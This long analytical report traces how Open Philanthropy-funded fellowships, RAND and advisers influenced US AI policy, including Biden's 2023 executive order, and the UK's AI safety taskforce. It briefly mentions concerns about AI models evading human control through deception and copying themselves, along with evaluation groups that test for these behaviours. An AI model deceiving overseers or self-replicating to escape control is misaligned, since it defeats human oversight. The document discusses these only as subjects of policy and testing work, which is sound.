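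Buchanan told the newspaper that he had obeyed the law and the ethics rules, that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and that both Biden and Trump had used the same authority to hire AI experts. His account of who supervised him fits the rules, under which the agency directs the work. Neither his account nor a personnel file can show where his views came from. OPM also advises that these agreements should guarantee that the expert can return to their old job or a similar one. That gives people on loan a reason to stay on good terms with their home organisation, though any official who hopes to return to a think tank has a similar reason.

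### The Horizon fellowships

Open Philanthropy's money went more directly into salaries through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, was on the team that launched CSET, where he studied the AI workforce and helped hire staff. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalls meeting people who knew the technology well but were risky to hire because they had no policy experience. He found few programmes to send them to, so he started one.

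Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship, which was first called the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first 15 fellows, or about $191,000 each, including the cost of running the programme. The grant record names every fellow and host. Ten fellows went to think tanks and other non-profits, one of them CSET. Three joined federal agencies and two went to the Senate, one to Martin Heinrich's office and one to a Commerce subcommittee. The fellowships focused on AI or biosecurity, but some of the work had little to do with AI or distant catastrophes. Zwetsloot's example of a success was a fellow who helped the health department run its programme of free Covid tests and masks.

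Horizon became a separate non-profit later that year. A Horizon job advertisement on MisuJob lists more than 80 placements since 2022 and another 35 fellows due to start in 2026. Applicants for 2027 had to answer written questions, give interviews and references, and complete a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026). Those accepted train part-time for about three months, then approach offices they want to work for. Most receive several offers. Horizon pays them between $78,000 and more than $190,000 a year, depending on experience, and the host office supervises their work. According to Opportunity Desk, Horizon also recruited in 2026 for an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends experienced people to executive branch offices to work on AI security.

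Horizon says over 90% of its former fellows have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. OPM tells agencies that the 1970 Act is not a way to change careers, and that they should not offer permanent posts to people on loan. Horizon's purpose is therefore hard to reconcile with the Act when an agency uses it to take a fellow, though the guidance does not apply to think tanks.

### Politico's investigation

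Horizon was little known until October 2023, when Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was relying on three colleagues for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing developers of advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. At least two fellows attended a closed Senate forum with the heads of technology companies.

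Politico also described Open Philanthropy's close ties to AI companies. The funder had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, and Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply.

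Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and so help smaller ones. He said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and denied that money motivated Open Philanthropy or its grantees. Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not pursue particular policy goals, select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risks, or direct them to particular offices.

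The offices mostly played down the fellows' role. Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior staff. Todd Young's spokesperson said his fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked mainly on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chipmaking, and the committee had since hired that person full-time. These statements are not strong evidence, because politicians seldom admit that outside staff wrote their bills. But Politico's evidence mostly concerned access, and Politico did not identify a clause that a fellow had written or a senator whose position a fellow had changed.

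According to a document Politico found, which Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022, the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts" but did not expect any particular worldview. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. Formal screening may not have mattered much, since a fellowship with Open Philanthropy's name on it would attract people who shared its concerns.

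### How openly Horizon disclosed its funding

The tie to Open Philanthropy was always public. The programme began under the funder's name, and both organisations published the fellows' names and hosts. The amounts were less clear. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from its first donor, and Levine would not say what Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the original grant. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the connection, and he wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

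Tax filings have since shown where some of Horizon's funding came from. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants to Horizon totalling $30.1 million from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of this in 2023, more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent organisation. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage donor-advised funds, and the filings do not show whose money it was. Open Philanthropy sometimes pays for grants through such funds, so its donors' share of the $30.1 million could be anywhere from about 39%, if none of that $14 million was theirs, to about 86%, if all of it was.

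Horizon has other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from anyone who seems to want a specific policy outcome. That rule would allow money from a donor who expects the right sort of people to reach good decisions on their own, which was roughly Open Philanthropy's theory when it funded CSET.

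### Ted Cruz's letters

On 1 July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Commerce and Transportation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had given agencies more than 100 tasks. The White House said they had finished the early ones on time while hiring only 150 people for AI roles, and Cruz suspected that staff on loan had done much of the work.

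In his letter to the science foundation, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz cited Politico's article and wrote that critics had "reasonable concerns" that such fellows were shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". He went further himself, saying that large AI companies were in effect influencing the administration from the inside. He named Moskovitz, who according to the New York Post was paying for fellows at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department.

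Cruz was right that the system lacked transparency. Agencies have not had to send their agreements to OPM since 1997, and GAO found that OPM did not know how often the government used the Act. GAO recommended collecting complete data, but OPM disagreed. Cruz asked the agencies for names, duties and copies of the agreements, which are needed to judge his charge.

Cruz's claims about money were weaker. He described the Act as a way for agencies to get talent "at no cost", but in the same letter he complained that the science foundation wanted funding to help support 1,630 people on loan. Buchanan's documents later showed that the government repaid Buchanan's employer. The claim about Moskovitz has more support in Horizon's case, since Open Philanthropy's list for 2022 includes a fellow in the Pentagon's policy office. But a donor who has invested in an AI company is not the company itself,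 and Cruz gave no example of a fellow who had changed a rule to suit either.

That September, Cruz widened his inquiry and asked Matheny to identify everyone at RAND who had worked with or for the federal government, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship Agenda* (2024). He also asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organisations had failed to register as foreign agents while trying to influence American AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) singles out GovAI in Britain, another Open Philanthropy grantee.

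### Fellows with other sponsors

Similar programmes existed before Open Philanthropy's. Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed to TechCongress, a non-profit, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society, which also fund technology fellows in Congress. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that technology executives helped fund dozens of science jobs in the Biden administration through the 1970 Act, and that Eric Schmidt had used it to support staff in science offices. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Open Philanthropy was running "the same playbook" as Schmidt.

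Companies have since gained a more direct route into government. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced the US Tech Force, a program to recruit about 1,000 technologists for one or two years, starting in spring 2026. Most were to be early in their careers, but Euronews (2025) reports that experienced employees of participating companies could also take leave to train and mentor them. A company employee on leave has a clearer conflict of interest than a Horizon fellow whose sponsor is funded by a shareholder, though a mentor may do less policy work.

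If Congress applied Stretton's principle to everyone, it would restrict many of these programmes, because sponsors usually pay for fellows in fields they care about. Congress would also need another source of expertise. As late as October 2026, no House member seemed to employ anyone directly to work only on AI, according to *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is staffing up?* (Irwin 2026). Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first. Zwetsloot has said he would prefer permanent government experts to fellowships, partly to keep corporate lobbyists from overpowering the staff.

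### From government to AI companies

Tarun Chhabra, the former CSET senior fellow who helped design the chip controls, worked at the National Security Council until 2025. He is now head of national security policy at Anthropic, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. In September 2023, while running RAND, Matheny took a part-time role on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. RAND told Politico that it had checked the appointment for conflicts and that he had no financial stake.

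A later job can cast doubt on an official's earlier decisions if the official had reason to expect it. Nothing in Chhabra's published biographies suggests that he had reason to expect a job at Anthropic, which was new when he was working on the controls in 2021. He may simply have joined a company that shared his views. The move matters more for its later effects, because Anthropic gained someone who knows how the controls work and which officials handle them. Federal law bars former officials from lobbying on matters they handled that involve specific parties, such as a contract, but that particular ban generally leaves them free to argue about broad policy.

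People also move from AI companies into government. Cruz's letter named Paul Christiano, who led a team at OpenAI before becoming head of AI safety at the government's AI Safety Institute, and Tantum Collins, who spent five years at Google DeepMind before joining the National Security Council. Zwetsloot said that having worked for a big AI company does not make someone its supporter, and that some former employees are quite critical.

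### What placement data can show about influence

Placement lists are good evidence of access, and they can disprove some claims, such as that Horizon supplied staff to only one party. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that by late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon's profiles show that two fellows worked on export controls, one for the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government.

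It is much harder to show that these placements changed policy. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to write it. Banks might have hosted the fellow because he already planned such a bill. Nor does a placement show that a fellow shares the donor's views. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI.

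The career figures have a similar weakness, because people who apply for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy, and many might have found another way in. Founders Pledge's charity evaluation *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow interviewed thought Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, but says it is too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

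Horizon may have the data for a better test of influence. Most of its fellows turn down at least one office that wanted them, so researchers could compare the bills, letters and hearing questions of offices that got a fellow with those of offices whose offers were declined. They could also compare the later careers of fellows with those of applicants who narrowly missed selection. Neither comparison would be perfect, since fellows choose their hosts, but both would show more about influence than listing more names would.

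## RAND and the 2023 US executive order, from press reports and the order's text

Outsiders can rarely tell which lines of a bill came from a fellow, but they can more easily examine RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI. Before Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, RAND staff had proposed similar measures to Congress in public testimony, which anyone can compare with the order.

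### RAND under Matheny

RAND manages four federally funded research centres, three for the Defense Department and one for the Department of Homeland Security. When Matheny became RAND's president in July 2022, its regular clients included many of the officials Open Philanthropy wanted to reach. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 and another $2.5 million in 2024, and let Matheny decide how to spend the money. Jeff Alstott, who had worked with Matheny in the White House, also joined RAND in 2022 and came to direct its Technology and Security Policy Center.

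Matheny had made his views public a month before the first gift. In his 8 March testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) asked senators to consider a regulatory framework for AI and to think about tracking where high-performance computing hardware went and how people used it. As with Danzig, the funder backed someone who already held views it liked.

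In June, Matheny (2023) was more specific. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, he told a House committee that companies should have to report large computing clusters, training runs and models, and suggested a size threshold for each. He also argued for safety on commercial grounds, saying that a major AI accident could make the United States lose its lead, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power. He added that government safety standards had helped American aircraft, car and drug makers win customers' trust.

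In September, Alstott (2023) made six proposals to a Senate subcommittee in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*. He went further than Matheny by proposing an independent assessment of each of the most advanced models, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. If a model was not safe enough, its development and release "could be held" until the developer had fixed the problems.

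Neither the June nor the September testimony mentions Open Philanthropy, which had been funding RAND since April. RAND's policy is to disclose who paid for its published research, but each testimony includes a note that it is not a research publication. Members of Congress could have found the grants on Open Philanthropy's website.

### Politico's investigation

On 15 December 2023 Brendan Bordelon, who had written about the Horizon fellows two months earlier, reported in Politico that RAND had played a key role in the order. Senator Cruz summarised Bordelon's findings in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to Cruz, Matheny had acknowledged, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped the White House draft it. Politico then reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly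 involved in section 4, on safety and security. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

In a passage quoted by the conservative site Liberty Nation, an AI researcher whom Politico did not name called RAND an "influence operation" because the researcher believed it had been the first to recommend priorities to the administration. If RAND had only helped the administration write down its own priorities, the researcher said, it would have been a "technical assistance operation". According to Liberty Nation, Politico also reported that the reporting requirements RAND had set out nearly duplicated Open Philanthropy's priorities.

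RAND replied that this was its normal work. Its spokesman Jeffrey Hiday said that RAND researches important topics and shares the results with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center on biological threats and emerging technologies, told VentureBeat that Politico had written in a "conspiratorial tone" about something RAND had done for decades. He also said the personal connections were unsurprising, because effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, and anyone with long experience in the field had probably dealt with them.

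Hiday and the unnamed researcher could both be right, because RAND can routinely share its research and still be the first to suggest a rule. The change since 2022 was in who chose the research questions. An agency that pays RAND for a study usually chooses the question. Open Philanthropy's gifts let Matheny choose, and his choices were likely to suit a donor that had picked him for his judgement.

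Cruz listed other links between RAND and people close to the funder. Matheny sat on Horizon's board, and Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND, had been on OpenAI's board until November 2023. But the letter is unreliable about some of these relationships. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies, although most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also described Matheny as a current trustee of Anthropic based on a 2023 company announcement, but VentureBeat had reported that Matheny's term would end that December.

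### Reporting duties and thresholds

Section 4.2 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), told the Commerce Department to collect three kinds of information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models":

- their current and planned training work, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model weights (the numbers that determine a model's answers), and how the company secured them
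- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous

The definition covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Companies also had to report any tests of whether a model could copy itself. Evading human control and self-copying are close to the concerns Karnofsky had written about in 2016, and a defence official would have been less likely to think of them unprompted.

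The order required anyone who owned a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. It also set one compute threshold for models and another for clusters, to apply until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions. The table compares these thresholds with RAND's proposals.

| Subject | Matheny, June 2023 | Alstott, September 2023 | Order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
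| Training runs | Report above 10^26 operations | Security duties and independent review, perhaps from 10^26 operations | Report above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| Clusters | Report above 1,000 AI chips | Report above 10,000 advanced AI chips | Report at 10^20 operations a second |
| Cloud customers | Identity checks before large training runs, through federal contracts | Identity checks for very large computations | Identity checks and reports on foreign customers |
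| Safety before release | Risk assessments and tests | Independent review, with power to hold a model back | Report of test results |
| Gene synthesis | No proposal | Compulsory screening of customers and orders | Screening framework, enforced through research funding |

The best evidence for Politico's account is the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Matheny had suggested the same number four months earlier, also for deciding which training runs a company must report. Still, others could have arrived at it separately. Alstott described 10^26 operations as several times more than any developer had yet used, so it was a natural round number for anyone who wanted to cover the next generation of models but not existing ones.

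The order was much more lenient on clusters than RAND was. A cluster running at 10^20 operations a second would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to complete a reportable training run, and longer in practice because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training at the time, so reaching the threshold would take about 100,000 of them, ten times Alstott's figure and a hundred times Matheny's. If RAND's drafts contained the limits from its testimony, someone in the government raised them substantially.

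The rules on model weights may have come from promises that leading AI companies made to the White House, rather than from RAND. Nevo pointed out that the companies had promised to secure their weights months before he and his RAND colleagues published a report on the subject. He said that neither he nor his centre had worked on the order or known about it, and that their work had not affected its security rules. This is a good argument that Nevo's report did not shape the rules, but a weaker one for RAND as a whole, because Matheny had asked for security requirements against the theft of large models in June, and the companies made their promises in July. Those promises were also voluntary, whereas the order made reporting compulsory.

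The cloud rules relied on an order that Trump signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, about foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. That same month Khan, then at CSET, proposed that cloud companies check the identity of customers who rented large amounts of computing power. Matheny and Alstott wanted such checks for all large customers, but Biden's drafters limited them to foreign customers, as Trump's order had.

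Cruz told Matheny that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. It addressed most of the same subjects, but usually imposed weaker duties. Alstott wanted developers to keep their models secure, while the order required them only to describe their security measures. Section 4 gave nobody the power to hold back an unsafe model, and it did not create the safe harbour that Alstott had proposed so that companies could tell each other about safety problems. Alstott had also warned that nobody could stop a model from spreading once its developer published it online. The order called for a public consultation and a report on that issue.

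### The Defense Production Act

A president needs authority from Congress to demand information from private companies. Biden's lawyers found it in the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require reports from companies to study whether American industry can support the national defence. None of RAND's three testimonies mentions this law, but government lawyers would have had to find a statute to support the reporting rules no matter who first suggested them.

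The choice of law affected how the government justified the rules. In a proposed regulation in the Federal Register (2024), Commerce argued that makers of military vehicles, satellites and cybersecurity software increasingly depended on AI. It said the government therefore needed to know which companies could build the most advanced models, whether hostile states could sabotage them, and whether they might cause accidents in places where "the margin for error is small". Under this reasoning, even a model's ability to copy itself was a matter of defence supply. In its early papers, CSET had tried to persuade security officials to take AI accidents seriously, and Commerce was now making that argument in a proposed regulation.

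Commerce sent a compulsory survey to AI developers on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. That September it proposed a regulation that would have turned the survey into quarterly reports on each company's work and its plans for the next six months. A company that no longer met the reporting conditions would have had to keep reporting until it had confirmed seven times that nothing had changed. Commerce promised to keep the survey answers confidential, which protects trade secrets but prevents outsiders from judging whether officials learned anything useful.

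Cruz described section 4 as a plan to control speech. The reporting rules don't support this, since they concern security, weapons, hacking and loss of control, and do not mention misinformation. Another part of the section dealt with labelling AI-generated images and text, but mainly through studies and guidance.

### Biosecurity

RAND's leaders repeatedly connected AI with biological weapons. According to RAND, Matheny told the House intelligence committee that synthetic biology and AI were two significant threats to national security. Alstott told senators that AI models could already help terrorists with attacks that would cause pandemics. Biden's executive order treated that as an open question. It directed the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make biological weapons, and the Defense Department to commission a study from the National Academies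 of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine.

The more practical measures concerned companies that make DNA to order. Alstott wanted the government to require these companies to check their customers and to screen every sequence above a certain length, for example 50 base pairs, for signs of a dangerous pathogen. The order directed the White House science office to write a screening framework within 180 days and to "encourage" companies to follow it. Agencies that fund biological research then had another 180 days to require their grantees to buy only from companies that followed the framework. Buyers without federal grants could still use companies that didn't.

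RAND is a plausible source for the order's provisions on DNA screening. Nevo's centre worked on DNA screening with money from Open Philanthropy, and he thought its work might have indirectly influenced provisions outside the security rules. Alstott had proposed both customer checks and sequence screening six weeks before Biden signed the order. However, the government already had guidance to work from, and the order told the science office to build on it.

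The lower threshold for biological models is harder to trace. It is 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold, presumably because a small model trained on genetic data could be dangerous in ways a small chatbot would not. RAND had people who could have suggested it, but the number is not in any of the three testimonies. Comparing RAND's written drafts with the order would probably show whether RAND did. Cruz asked Matheny to explain in detail what RAND had contributed and to name everyone who had worked on it.

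### Parts of the order with other origins

Safety was one of eight principles in the order. Another committed the government to supporting workers, including through collective bargaining, and warned against using AI to undermine their rights or subject them to undue surveillance. A third concerned discrimination in hiring, housing, healthcare and the justice system. That principle built on the White House's own Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and on an earlier Biden order about racial equity. None of RAND's proposals resembles these passages, which reflect the long-standing concerns of unions, civil rights groups and Biden's party.

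The drafters also wanted to stop dominant companies from using their control of chips, computing power and data against smaller rivals. This aim is in tension with Cruz's claim that the order protected powerful AI companies, though reporting rules can favour large firms whatever else an order contains.

A few provisions outside the reporting rules resemble the network's earlier work. The order made it easier for foreign AI experts to get visas, and CSET had studied immigration since 2019. In March 2023 Matheny had recommended watermarks for detecting AI-generated text and fake videos, and more short-term government jobs for private-sector experts. Versions of both ideas appear in the order. But universities and technology companies had wanted easier visas for years, so these similarities are weak evidence of the network's influence.

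The critics Politico cited had reason to concentrate on section 4, even though it was only part of a long order, because section 4.2 led to direct duties for AI developers. The principles on work and civil rights were instructions to government agencies.

### Revocation and what followed

RAND researchers Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra warned in an April 2024 paper that a new president could overturn the order, and recommended that Congress consider more permanent laws. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Later that month he told officials to review everything agencies had done under it, according to the Federal Register (2025). Commerce's rule on quarterly reports was still a proposal at the time.

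A separate Biden administration rule went further in January 2025, when the Commerce Department added export controls on the weights of some of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with parts of it, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2025).

The legal power behind the reporting rules outlasted the order. An earlier executive order had delegated the Defense Production Act's information-gathering powers to Commerce, so a later administration could send AI companies another survey without a new law from Congress. The law firm Pillsbury reports that California and New York have passed laws regulating frontier (the most advanced) AI models. Members of both parties in Congress have circulated a draft that would create federal rules and temporarily override some state AI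 laws.

In 2026 the Trump administration moved towards oversight of AI. Fortune (2026) reported in May that it was about to adopt policies it had once criticised, because of national security concerns. On 2 June Trump signed a new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order calls for agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

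Biden's officials decided which models to cover mainly by the computing power used in training, while Trump's will look at what a model can do. Trump's order is voluntary, focuses on cyberattacks and bars the use of its provisions to authorize compulsory licensing. It is closer to Alstott's testimony than Biden's order was in one respect, because government experts can test a model themselves before release instead of reading the developer's results.

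Within two weeks of the ban on licensing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to the withdrawal of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the controls as effectively a licensing regime that could eventually extend to other companies.

### RAND's AI work in 2025 and 2026

RAND kept its president and its access to Congress after Biden left office. The Washington Examiner described Matheny as RAND's chief executive in April 2026. Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND continued into 2025, according to Good Ventures.

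In March 2025 RAND's Jim Mitre told the Senate Armed Services Committee that artificial general intelligence might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon". His example, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), was a system so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's computer defences that its owner would gain a large advantage by moving first. In 2023 Matheny had told Congress that the United States could lose its lead in AI because of an accident. Mitre warned instead about what a country might gain by getting ahead, which senators could take as a reason for safety testing or for a faster race.

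## Advisers behind the UK's AI taskforce and safety institute, from appointment records

In September 2023, the British government named RAND's Jeff Alstott and his colleagues as partners in its work on AI safety, the same month he proposed AI rules to the US Senate. RAND was one of several organisations with effective altruist funding that helped Britain set up the first state body for testing advanced AI models. The government published the names of its first advisers, senior staff and partners, so outsiders can check how many had ties to effective altruism.

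### From growth to safety in eight weeks

On 24 April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. According to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce would spend the money on AI infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, and would give Britain "sovereign" capabilities. The plan included safety, but largely as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public.

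By 18 June the emphasis had changed, and the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research a key focus for the months before an international summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that Hogarth, the new chair, had signed an open letter in March calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. This history of British AI policy is detailed, but it was written at GovAI, which belongs to the network of funded organisations it partly describes.

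On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. At the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the United States, China and other countries signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute.

### Advisers and senior staff

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven members of its advisory board in September. Most reports of ties to effective altruism come from Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an investigation by The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit. The table ranks grants above jobs at funded organisations, and jobs above personal associations. "None reported" means neither the government nor Byline Times mentioned a tie, though one may have existed.

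| Person | Role in 2023 | Strongest tie | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | Grant | $5 million from an FTX fund to Ought, a non-profit on whose board he sat |
| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board | Grant | $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy to Mila, his research institute |
| David Krueger | Helped plan the research | Grant | About $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies |
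| Jade Leung | Senior researcher | Job | Came from OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy had funded |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | None reported | Technology investor |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of advisory board | None reported | Co-founder of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First |
| Ollie Ilott | Director | None reported | Civil servant from the Prime Minister's office |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | None reported | Machine learning professor at Oxford |
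| Rumman Chowdhury | Work on social harms | None reported | Came from the non-profit Humane Intelligence |
| Matt Collins, Anne Keast-Butler, Alex van Someren | Advisory board | None reported | National security officials |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Advisory board | None reported | Family doctor and head of a medical body |

Only two of the seven board members had a reported tie, and Bengio's was weak. According to Byline Times' figures, Google had promised or given Mila $10 million since 2016, about four times as much as Open Philanthropy. Bengio had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, so the government had an obvious reason to want him on the board.

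Christiano was much closer to the movement. He had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and was sharing a home with its executive director, Karnofsky, when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, where Christiano then worked. The grant to Ought came from a different donor, FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, who gave heavily to effective altruist causes before the exchange collapsed in 2022.

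Byline Times wrote that Krueger "personally received" his $2.3 million, but did not name the donors or say whether the money paid for his research group at Cambridge. Academics' grants usually go to their universities.

Leung's former job at OpenAI is weak evidence of a tie to the network. If a 2017 grant is enough to make it count, then nearly every researcher who ever left the company has the same tie. Better evidence that she knew the network well is that in 2021 she co-wrote GovAI's review of American policy tools with CSET's Saif Khan and others.

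Funded organisations were more prominent among the researchers below this level. When Hogarth arrived in June, the technology department employed one specialist in advanced AI, who had three years' experience. The taskforce named five previous employers of its first recruits. Two were companies, Microsoft and DeepMind. Open Philanthropy had funded the other three, which were the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) counted 150 years of combined experience on the team by the end of October, but did not say how many of those years people had spent at each employer.

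### Partner organisations

The taskforce had 11 partners by the end of October. Donors close to the movement had directly funded at least five of them.

| Partner | Work | Funding from the movement's donors |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Security research | Open Philanthropy |
| Redwood Research | AI safety research | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for AI Safety | Research and links with scientists | Open Philanthropy and FTX |
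| ARC Evals, now METR | Tests of whether models can act and copy themselves unaided | Open Philanthropy, through its parent organisation |
| Apollo Research | Tests for deception by models | Open Philanthropy |
| OpenMined | Software for giving researchers access to models | Indirect, through CSET's grant programme |
| Trail of Bits, Advai, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, Collective Intelligence Project | Cybersecurity, AI testing, biosecurity and social effects | None reported |

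The two evaluation groups covered dangers that governments had hardly studied. ARC Evals was part of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had co-founded and Karnofsky advised. It had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. Apollo Research helped the taskforce study how people might lose control of an AI system. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* later described both groups as specialists that had emerged because different risks need different expertise. A government that wanted such tests in 2023 had few other groups to choose from, so its choice of partners is limited evidence of what its officials believed.

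Two British policy organisations funded by the movement's donors were not on the list. GovAI's influence is easiest to see in the word "frontier". Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote GovAI's history, was lead author of a 2023 paper on "frontier AI regulation", which argued that governments could concentrate on the few models able to cause severe harm. The taskforce added the word to its name that September. But OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had also used it when they formed the Frontier Model Forum, so officials could have taken it from the companies.

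The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, has received money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supports work on extreme risks. In February 2024, after the government again declined to propose binding rules for AI developers, the centre warned of "considerable risks to moving too slowly". Labour promised such rules before winning that year's election, but Ritchie and colleagues reported in July 2025 that it had not yet introduced them. Funded groups in Britain thus had more success with model testing than with regulation of AI companies.

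### Press criticism and replies

In autumn 2023, Politico reported on the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's AI plans. Byline Times cited that story for further concerns about ARC and argued that the taskforce might neglect public safety because of its members' private interests. It also complained that the focus on future models distracted from the harm AI was already doing.

Some of its best evidence did not concern effective altruism. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, as The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) also notes. Clifford was Sunak's representative for a summit at which governments would discuss companies like DeepMind. He had taken a sabbatical from Entrepreneur First, but that alone would not have removed his stake.

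The technology department did not respond to Byline Times' questions, including whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. It had earlier published some safeguards, under which Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, and the taskforce promised that all appointments would follow the department's conflict-of-interest policy. Without published declarations from the other advisers, outsiders could not check whether the policy worked well.

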